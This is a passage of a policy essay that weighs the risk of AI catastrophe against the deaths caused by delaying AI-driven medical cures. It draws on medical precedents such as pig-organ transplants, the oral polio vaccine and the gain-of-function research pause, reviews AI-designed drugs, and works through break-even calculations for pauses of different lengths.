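The journalist Kelsey Piper accepted much of the case for speed in a 2023 essay, *The Costs of Caution*. She was replying to a man who had asked on Twitter how supporters of an AI moratorium could face people with terminal illnesses, and she agreed that his objection deserved a full answer. She thought good enough medical technology could prevent nearly all deaths. AI systems that could do the work of human scientists might increase the number of top biomedical researchers from tens of thousands to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.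 She wrote that someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should expect a good chance of one within years of such systems arriving.

Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still favored slowing down, because a catastrophe would leave no chance of recovery. Her view depended on the assumption that researchers had made little progress on building AI safely, and she was optimistic about what they could do with much more time.

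Emma Pierson, a professor who works on AI, would be among the first to gain from a cure for cancer. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that she carries a mutation that gives women a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40. She is 35. Her mother had breast cancer at 45, and surgeons had removed Pierson's own ovaries a few weeks earlier. Dario Amodei, her former mentor, has predicted that advanced AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95 percent. Pierson still hoped that OpenAI's next major model would disappoint.

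Her essay is powerful testimony but a weaker test than it seems, because she also doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. Cancer data come from experiments and trials that cannot run at the speed of a computer, and she thinks scientists have not yet made full use of existing AI tools. If she is right, she gives up little by waiting. Piper, who expects AI to produce the cures, has a harder position to hold.

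In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström asks who is entitled to make the choice. He begins with a taxi driver who asks his passenger whether to jump the gap in a bridge that is starting to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills the passenger and the two relatives riding along, so any sensible passenger would say no.

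A passenger could refuse this offer out of self-interest alone. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 percent chance of death reduces life expectancy by almost five months. Bostrom's surgery offers centuries of life in return for its risk, so the taxi example does not show that he is wrong. The example is still relevant because the driver asked the passenger before taking the risk.

In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since somebody would always refuse, but that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would be baffled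 by the question rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent.

In response to the surgery comparison in Bostrom's paper, a commenter pointed out that a surgeon asks the patient, whereas in Bostrom's analysis a planner works out when to operate. The patient might care about having a world that doesn't end, or one they can understand, as well as about years of healthy life.

### Pig organs

Medicine has dealt with risks to third parties before. One of the clearest examples is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or cells into people. The patient could gain a working kidney or heart, and in the late 1990s more than 4,000 Americans a year died while waiting for a human organ. But animal viruses can adapt to people, as the chimpanzee virus that became HIV did, and one could spread from the patient to family members, hospital staff and then the public.

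In 1997, Clive Patience, Yasuhiro Takeuchi and Robin Weiss reported that retroviruses from pigs could infect human cells in the laboratory. Breeders could not remove these viruses by keeping the animals clean, because they are part of the pig's DNA. That October the FDA halted American trials of pig tissue, then let them resume within months once companies had tests for the virus.

Fritz Bach, a transplant researcher at Harvard, and several colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 1998 that a patient's consent was not enough, because the patient could not consent on behalf of everyone else. They proposed a moratorium until the public had debated the question. Häggström asks for something similar on a larger scale. The United States did not adopt the moratorium. Its 2001 guidelines called for lifelong monitoring of recipients, a ban on their donating blood, and storage of their samples for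 50 years. Ordinary trial participants can quit at any time, but these patients agree to be monitored for life to protect other people.

Waiting did patients little harm at first, because the transplants did not work. The human immune system destroyed ordinary pig organs, often within minutes, and scientists needed years of genetic engineering to overcome this. Some companies abandoned the field around 2000, but it is hard to tell whether they left because of fear of viruses or because of organ rejection.

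Meanwhile the evidence became more reassuring. In 1999, Khazal Paradis and colleagues reported that none of the 160 people they tested who had been exposed to living pig tissue showed signs of infection with the pig retrovirus. But in 2022, David Bennett, the first person to receive a heart from a genetically modified pig, died two months after the transplant, and his doctors found a pig virus in the heart that their screening had missed. The virus had not spread to anyone else.

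The FDA allowed the first formal trials of modified pig kidneys in 2025. United Therapeutics planned to begin with six patients and expand to as many as 50, with lifelong checks for animal infections. Another company, eGenesis, had used gene editing to disable the retroviruses in its pigs.

Regulators could manage the risk to third parties in this way because there were few recipients and doctors knew who they were. If a recipient became infected, they could trace that person's contacts and stop the trial. A popular AI model reaches millions of people in its first week, so a comparable approach would mean limiting who may use it, as Anthropic did when it first offered Mythos only to selected partners.

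### The live polio vaccine

Albert Sabin's oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which multiplies in the gut and can pass to other people. Unvaccinated neighbors may become immune this way without a dose, but the virus occasionally regains its strength and paralyzes someone.

The United States licensed the oral polio vaccine in the early 1960s, after Soviet doctors had given it to millions of people. The wait did Americans little harm because Jonas Salk's injected vaccine, which contains killed virus and cannot cause polio, had been available since 1955.

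By 1980 wild polio no longer circulated in the United States, and the oral vaccine had become the main cause of the disease there. It paralyzed 154 Americans over the next two decades, about eight a year. Roughly a third of them had not taken the vaccine but had caught the virus from someone who had. Health officials kept using it because it was cheap, easy to give and better at stopping the virus from spreading, which mattered if a traveler brought polio back. They began to replace it with the injected vaccine in 1997 and finished in 2000.

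The harm from this delay was the opposite of what the FDA's critics would predict. The victims were identifiable, their doctors knew the cause, and a safer vaccine was available. Officials still tolerated the harm for years because they judged that the public gained more from the oral vaccine. Unlike most drugs, that vaccine spread both its risks and its benefits through the community, so the people it endangered were also among those it protected.

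Withdrawal did not always end the danger, because a virus from a vaccine could keep spreading. In 2016 health officials around the world stopped using the part of the oral vaccine that protected against type 2 polio, since the wild form of that type had disappeared. Strains descended from the vaccine were still circulating, and they spread among children without immunity to type 2. They paralyzed about a thousand people in 2020 alone, and in 2022 one paralyzed an unvaccinated man in New York State.

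### The pause on gain-of-function research

Some virologists alter dangerous viruses to learn which changes would let them spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011, two laboratories produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza similarly to humans. Researchers hoped that knowing the warning signs would help the world prepare vaccines, so in principle everyone could benefit, but everyone also bore the risk that such a virus would escape.

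In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let roughly half of them continue. Some of these were meant to produce mice that could catch MERS, which scientists needed to test drugs and vaccines. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

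The scientists disagreed widely about the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of this work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic, and put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that a lab escape would lead to spread between people less than once in billions of years. No trial could show which estimate was right, and the government acted without an agreed one.

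The harm from the pause is equally uncertain. Nobody has pointed to a vaccine or treatment that patients received late because of it, but the victims of drug loss can't be identified either, so the absence of examples proves little. The pause affected few projects, and scientists could study the same viruses by other methods, which suggests the harm was modest.

This is the closest of the three precedents to an AI pause. The risk was improbable and global, the benefits were indirect, and the government chose to wait without proof of harm. But it halted only a narrow set of experiments, and it could do so by withholding its own money. Private investors fund most advanced AI, so a government would have to stop it by law, and the technology has many more uses.

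### Future patients and the missing consent

Opponents of delay reply that patients and third parties are hard to separate. Nearly everyone will eventually need treatment for heart disease, cancer or dementia, so nearly everyone stands to gain from the technology that puts them at risk. On this view, humanity resembles a single patient considering an operation, or a community deciding whether to use the oral polio vaccine.

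The reply has force, but it doesn't make everyone's interests the same. Extinction would take about 70 years from a healthy child and a few months from someone with terminal cancer, who needs a cure soonest. Children also cannot consent to the risk. Many people already die of treatable diseases because they can't afford treatment. People in that position have reason to wonder whether new cures would reach them, but they would be exposed to the extinction risk either way.

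The second reply is that nobody consented to the status quo either. People die under the status quo too, as Bostrom argues, and a government that orders a pause does not ask permission from those who will die during it. If it is wrong to launch without the agreement of most of humanity, it might also be wrong to delay cures without it, since a global majority could vote for speed.

Häggström's supporters can answer that people normally need permission to endanger others, but not to refrain from doing so. A taxi driver has to ask before jumping the bridge, but not before stopping. This distinction works well for a developer that chooses to wait, but less well for a government that forbids willing developers and patients to go ahead, which is Barnett's complaint about the gunman and the surgeon. Even then, the government would be preventing the developer from endangering third parties, which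 is among the more widely accepted reasons for using force.

### Which releases carry the risk

Most AI releases could not cause a catastrophe. A slightly better program for reading scans or summarizing medical records endangers, at most, the patients whose doctors rely on it. The drug-lag argument applies to such programs with little change, since a rule that delayed all of them would cause avoidable deaths without reducing the risk of extinction.

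The 272 experts surveyed put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks between 2025 and 2030 at 21 percent on average. Their definition of catastrophe probably includes events far short of extinction. If 1,000 important releases in that period contributed equally to the risk, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 4,000. If ten of them carried all of it, each would carry a risk of about 2 percent, and reviewing those ten would address the whole danger while delaying only one release in a hundred.

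A regulator would have to know which ten, and Carpenter and Ezell explain why that is harder than for drugs. The FDA approves a particular molecule, which doesn't change afterward. Companies and users can train an AI model further or connect it to other software, which may change what it can do, and it is not obvious when the result counts as a new product. The June order relies on classified tests of hacking ability, which could identify one kind of dangerous model and miss others.

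The most dangerous models may also be the most useful for medicine. The Atlantic reports that Anthropic blocked most basic biology questions when it released Fable because it feared someone might use the model to develop biological weapons. The restriction, which was meant to be temporary, made Fable far less useful for cancer research than older and weaker models. A regulator that reviewed only the riskiest systems would spare most AI products from delay, but it could still delay those most likely to produce a cure.

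## Whether slower AI would mean later cures, and at what price

Pierson thought she would lose little by waiting for AI because she doubted it would cure cancer soon. A pause would lead to more deaths from disease only if AI finds treatments faster than people would without it, those treatments reach patients sooner, and finding them requires the kind of system a government would pause. The number of deaths also depends on how long the pause lasts.

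### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two large trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus, the company that identified it in 2020, assessed more than 13,000 compounds using both physics simulation and machine learning, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

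Rentosertib is a better example of a drug that AI helped develop faster. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is often fatal. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Its scientists reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they went from the target to a candidate drug in about 18 months. This usually takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

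| Step | Rentosertib |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the drug | About 18 months |
| First trials in people | Began in 2021 |
| Mid-stage trial | 71 patients over 12 weeks; on the highest dose lung capacity grew by 98.4 mL, while the placebo group lost 20.3 mL |
| Final trial | First patient in September 2026; about 320 patients in China, each treated for a year |
| Main results | Estimated for October 2029 |

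The mid-stage result is encouraging, but that trial split only 71 patients among several doses and a placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls the new trial the world's first final-stage test of a drug from generative AI. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the new trial began, if all goes well.

Other drugs have done worse. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Recursion's drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain turned out to be safe, but there was little evidence that it worked (Rogelberg 2025, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*).

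These failures fit a pattern that the Boston Consulting Group found in about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. ProMarket reports that 80 to 90 percent of them passed Phase 1, which tests safety in a small group, compared with about half of ordinary drugs. In Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug helps patients, about 40 percent passed, which is the industry's usual rate. At these rates, about 34 of every 100 AI-discovered drugs entering trials would reach the final phase, compared with 20 of every 100 ordinary drugs. That gain may come partly from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programs work on well-understood diseases and types of molecule, where safety problems are less likely.

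The drugs in late trials come from the AI of several years ago, and current systems are much better at design. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes using the company's models to design binders, proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, which takes a specialist weeks or months per target. The models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and between 22 and 35 percent of the designs worked in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports that by October the company was working with six drug developers and had begun its own programs, including some for childhood muscular dystrophy.

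A binder is an early step toward a drug, and nobody knows yet whether drugs that start this way will do better in Phase 2. The evidence so far supports the claim that AI has cut years from the start of the process, but it doesn't yet show that AI picks treatments that are more likely to work.

### The years that faster discovery leaves alone

Anthropic has promised tools that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If the whole process sped up that much, a wait of 10 to 15 years would shrink to little more than one year, as the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi point out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. But they expect trials and approval to limit how much sooner drugs become available.

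Suppose that discovery takes five years, and that trials and approval take eight. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 13 years to 8.5, and making it a hundred times faster cuts it only to about eight. Similarly, AI saved rentosertib's developers two and a half to three and a half years at the start, but the drug will have spent more than eight years in trials by the time the main results arrive.

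Trials of cancer drugs take longer still, averaging 10.8 years across the three phases. They cost $671 million per drug, including the cost of failures and capital, and fewer than 5 percent of drugs get through. Faster design doesn't supply the money or patients needed to test the additional candidates it produces. Rogelberg reports that venture capital firms made more than 40 investments in AI drug companies in 2021, worth about $1.8 billion, and fewer than 20 by September 2025, worth about half as much.

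A pause in AI would harm patients less if there were too few trials to test all the promising drugs. Suppose the industry can start testing 100 new drugs a year and 300 good candidates are already waiting. If a pause stops laboratories from designing more for a year, trials continue at the same rate and the queue shrinks to 200. Patients lose only to the extent that the new designs would have been better than those in the queue.

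Long trials do not by themselves reduce the harm from a pause. If a cure needs eight years of testing, a one-year pause moves its arrival from the ninth year to the tenth, and patients still go without it for an extra year. Kazman made the same point about slow uptake of new drugs. The pause causes as many deaths as it would if trials were short, but they come later, when few people would connect them with the pause.

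After a drug is approved, somebody has to make it, deliver it and pay for it. The first modern pill to cure hepatitis C went on sale in the United States in late 2013 at $84,000 for a standard course. Much cheaper copies later became available in many poorer countries. Even so, the World Health Organization estimated that by the end of 2022, nine years after that first pill went on sale, only about a fifth of infected people had received treatment, and that hepatitis C killed roughly 240,000 people that year.

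Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of human-level ability are unlikely to bring large, quick reductions in death rates before anyone launches superintelligence, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach the whole world. But his main models assume that death rates fall as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully. This assumption has little effect on his simplest result. If cures took ten years to arrive after the launch, the risk he calculates people could tolerate would fall only from 97 to 96 percent, because most people would survive the ten years and then gain centuries. The assumption matters much more for the modest benefits that most patients would recognize, such as better cancer drugs.

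### Whether better AI could shorten trials too

Opponents of a pause can reply that today's trials are slow partly because today's drugs are weak. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect it has to detect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. If AI produced much better treatments, companies could recruit patients sooner, and the results would be clear early. Zasocitinib was far more effective than placebo after only 16 weeks.

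AI can also help with paperwork. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* collects claims from companies that use or sell the tools. Merck reports cutting the time to draft a trial report from 180 hours to 80. Takeda and Weave Bio report cutting the time to prepare an application to begin human trials from about 100 hours to 3.7, though that figure rests on two cases. A finished trial report takes an average of 83 days after researchers close the trial's database, so even eliminating that wait in all three phases would save only about eight months.

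Epstein and Niazi think regulators could drop some trials altogether. For a near-copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory analysis can show so much that a trial in patients adds little. They contrast this with a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug that works by a mechanism nobody has tested in people. Scientists don't know whether blocking that mechanism changes the disease, so no AI prediction, however confident, could replace a trial.

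So the largest hoped-for benefits are the hardest to speed up. Treatments for dementia and ageing would mostly be of new kinds, and trials take years because these conditions progress slowly. Researchers could save time by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the outcome, but they would have to show that it was reliable. Irregular heartbeats seemed to be a reliable early sign until the trial of encainide and flecainide.

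### Narrow tools and general agents

A government might avoid the choice between cures and safety by pausing only the most capable general systems. Guy Raveh suggested this in February 2026, in a comment on Barnett's essay arguing for faster AI. He wrote that most scientific advances seemed to come from programs like AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. These programs are separate from the language models that worry people, so in principle they could speed up while language models slowed down.

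Barnett expects AlphaFold to do far less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs, because he thinks medical progress depends on many other industries. More medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, for example, because they also required large-scale helium liquefaction. He argues that better medical AI alone would likewise not reverse ageing or cure cancer. In his view, general agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so removing the danger would also remove some of the usefulness.

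The record to date favors Raveh. Developers found rentosertib and zasocitinib with specialized methods, before today's general agents existed. Anthropic's binder experiment supports Barnett less than it first appears to, because the general models got their results by running specialized protein programs that designers already use every day, as Horsman (2026) explains in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*. The models chose the programs, ran them in order and filtered the results. Anthropic gave them instructions on how to run such a project, which came to about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book.

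That contribution still matters because people without training in protein design can now attempt it. General models can also improve the narrow tools. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal research model sped up more than 30 specialized biology programs about fourfold in under four weeks. A pause in 2026 would delay whatever the next general model could do that the current ones can't, but it would not undo these gains, since the faster programs exist and Anthropic is publishing the code.

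Over the next few years, a pause limited to training more capable general AI systems would probably not delay most of the drugs now in development. Barnett's argument is stronger for ending ageing, a larger and more distant goal that may well require systems able to run a great deal of science and industry.

Bostrom's own model gives a further reason to develop narrow medical tools, because cures that don't depend on superintelligence would mean fewer deaths while waiting for it. He notes that if people became confident that ordinary progress would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. The first five years would carry today's risk of death and the other 45 about a tenth of it, so the whole wait would carry about as much risk as nine and a half years do now.

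### How long real delays are

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

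The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can run smaller experiments during the delay and its competitors don't have to wait. If the most useful capabilities also arrive two or three days later, the treatments that depend on them will be delayed by roughly as much.

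Even the longer proposed delays are short compared with the time it takes to develop a drug. Amodei's essay suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country's most advanced laboratories stopped improving their models, a rival would need about a year to catch up, which sets a practical limit on how long one country could pause alone.

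### The break-even risk reduction

The death toll of a delay can be estimated in the same way as for beta-blockers. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented a share *s* of those deaths without the delay, then a delay of *T* years causes 62 million × *s* × *T* deaths.

Against this, the delay may reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. If it lowers that chance by *R*, and the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, it saves 8.2 billion × *R* lives on average. The delay saves lives on balance when

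*R × 8.2 billion > 62 million × s × T*

so the break-even risk reduction is 62 million × *s* × *T* ÷ 8.2 billion. If AI would have prevented a quarter of deaths and the delay lasts a year, the toll is 15.5 million, and the break-even is 15.5 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or 0.19 percentage points. A one-year pause would be worthwhile, on this count, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe from, say, 5 percent to 4.8 percent.

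A quarter is a generous share. It is more than all the deaths from cancer, which number about 10 million a year. The table shows how the result changes with the share and the length of the delay:

| Delay in the arrival of cures | Deaths if the share is 25 percent | Break-even at 5 percent | Break-even at 25 percent | Break-even at 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2½ days | 110,000 | 0.0003 points | 0.0013 points | 0.005 points |
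| 6 weeks | 1.8 million | 0.004 points | 0.02 points | 0.09 points |
| 1 year | 15.5 million | 0.04 points | 0.19 points | 0.76 points |
| 10 years | 155 million | 0.4 points | 1.9 points | 7.6 points |

The calculation should count only the deaths whose prevention the delay would hold up. Suppose AI could eventually prevent a quarter of deaths, but narrow tools and existing models would deliver half of that benefit anyway, and a shortage of trials would hold up half of the rest regardless. The delay then affects about 6 percent of deaths, and the break-even for a one-year delay falls to roughly 0.05 percentage points.

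These figures are small because only about one person in 130 dies in a given year, while a catastrophe would kill everyone. But 110,000 deaths is a large toll for a delay that few people outside the industry noticed. The estimate assumes that AI will be preventing 15.5 million deaths a year, far more than it does now.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and would refuse a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point. The formula supports the first choice, because a ten-point reduction counts as saving 820 million lives, while the delay would lose 15.5 million, or 62 million even if AI could have prevented every death in the world that year.

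The second example is closer. One percentage point is worth 82 million lives, and the delay would lose 155 million if AI would have prevented a quarter of deaths. Barnett's estimate of nearly a billion is too high, because only 620 million people would die from all causes in ten years at the present rate. He is still right to refuse the delay if AI would have prevented more than about 13 percent of deaths. If the share is closer to 6 percent, the delay would lose about 39 million lives and be worthwhile.

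Many possible policies lie between Barnett's examples. At the 25 percent share, a one-year delay for a single point would save more than five lives for each one lost. Barnett would reject such a pause because he doubts it would achieve even that much, so he disagrees with supporters of a pause mainly about *R*.

### Life-years and future generations

Counting deaths gives an 85-year-old's death from cancer the same weight as a child's. Most people who die of disease are old, while the average person alive has about 40 years left. If each prevented death gave someone 15 more years, a one-year delay that led to 15.5 million deaths would lose about 230 million years of life. A catastrophe that killed all 8.2 billion people would lose 328 billion. Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the reduction in catastrophe risk needed to offset a one-year delay from 0.19 percentage points to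 0.07.

If AI would end ageing, a person who dies while waiting loses centuries of life. Everyone a catastrophe kills would lose the same centuries, so the two kinds of death count about equally again. AI would also prevent nearly all deaths rather than a quarter, and the break-even for a one-year delay is about 0.76 percentage points.

Bostrom's timing model gives a much higher figure because it assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. That matches an average of 40 years left to live, but it implies 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Most people die in old age, so fewer would die during a short pause than the model suggests. With the actual death rate, and if the risk falls by a fifth each year, his formula favors launching when the risk reaches about 3 percent instead of 10 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, that means waiting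 about eight years instead of three. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than eight years, because the death rate among people now alive rises as they age.

Counting future generations lowers the break-even further. About 130 million children are born each year, so extinction would prevent some 13 billion births in the next century. If they are added to the people alive now, the break-even for a one-year delay falls from 0.19 points to 0.07. With the 10²³ future lives in Bostrom's 2003 argument, the break-even is so close to zero that almost any reduction in risk would justify the wait. Barnett's objections to that argument don't affect the figures of 0.19 and 0.07, which depend only on people now alive and the next hundred years of births.

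### What a month of pause buys

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) derives an estimate from the judgments of forecasters at the AI Futures Project. They think that, at full speed, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. They put the chance at about 40 percent if outside assessors could limit each company's risk.

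Gan models the safer case as a 12-month pause at the start of the period, during which safety research continues, and asks how productive that research would have to be. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, since *e* to the power −1.386 is 0.25. If each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent, 35.6 percent of it, or 0.493, remains after twelve months. Keeping the existing model in use during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

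The 8.3 percent is therefore a restatement of what the forecasters already believed, and the drop from 75 to 40 percent is an assumption of the calculation. The figure is still useful because it can be set against the toll. At the 25 percent share, a one-month delay costs about 1.3 million lives. These are the expected lives saved by a one-month pause, after allowing for the danger of the existing model:

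| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | Research as productive as in Gan's scenario | Research a tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 240 million | 20 million |
| 25 percent | 140 million | 12 million |
| 5 percent | 32 million | 3 million |
| 1 percent | 7 million | 0.6 million |
| 0.1 percent | 0.7 million | 0.06 million |

In this calculation, a month's pause is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.2 percent, or about 2 percent if safety research is a tenth as productive. Gan notes that other estimates are much lower than 75 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, and one group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100. All of these would justify the pause in both columns of the table. Someone who agrees with Barnett that the risk is very low and that delay barely reduces it would be in the bottom right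 corner, where the pause causes about twenty times as many deaths as it prevents.

The later months of a pause may improve safety less than the earlier ones. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a sufficiently capable system exists. He assumes a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years. A pause before that system exists would make patients wait longer for cures while researchers could study only weaker models.

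Waiting also produces information. In another of Bostrom's models, researchers don't know whether the risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and consider each equally likely, so their average estimate is 50 percent. They then run a crude test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20 percent risk passes four times in five. One pass lowers the average estimate to about 20 percent, and a second lowers it to about 12, even without any improvement in the system itself. Bostrom concludes that governments should commit to a rule that brings the launch forward after passes and delays it after failures, instead of fixing a date.

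Gan also considers a government that wants to guarantee a limit on the monthly risk without falling more than a year behind schedule. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if a laboratory devotes all its computers to it, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the scenario, no rule can guarantee both the risk limit and a delay of at most a year.

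One policy that comes close is to spend the first year only on safety research and then follow the original development plan. Since computing power would quadruple during that year, the company could keep the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Under the least favorable productivity at which this works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services and get no service until development ends. Hospitals and drug laboratories that depended on the company's models would also go without, unless the government exempted them.
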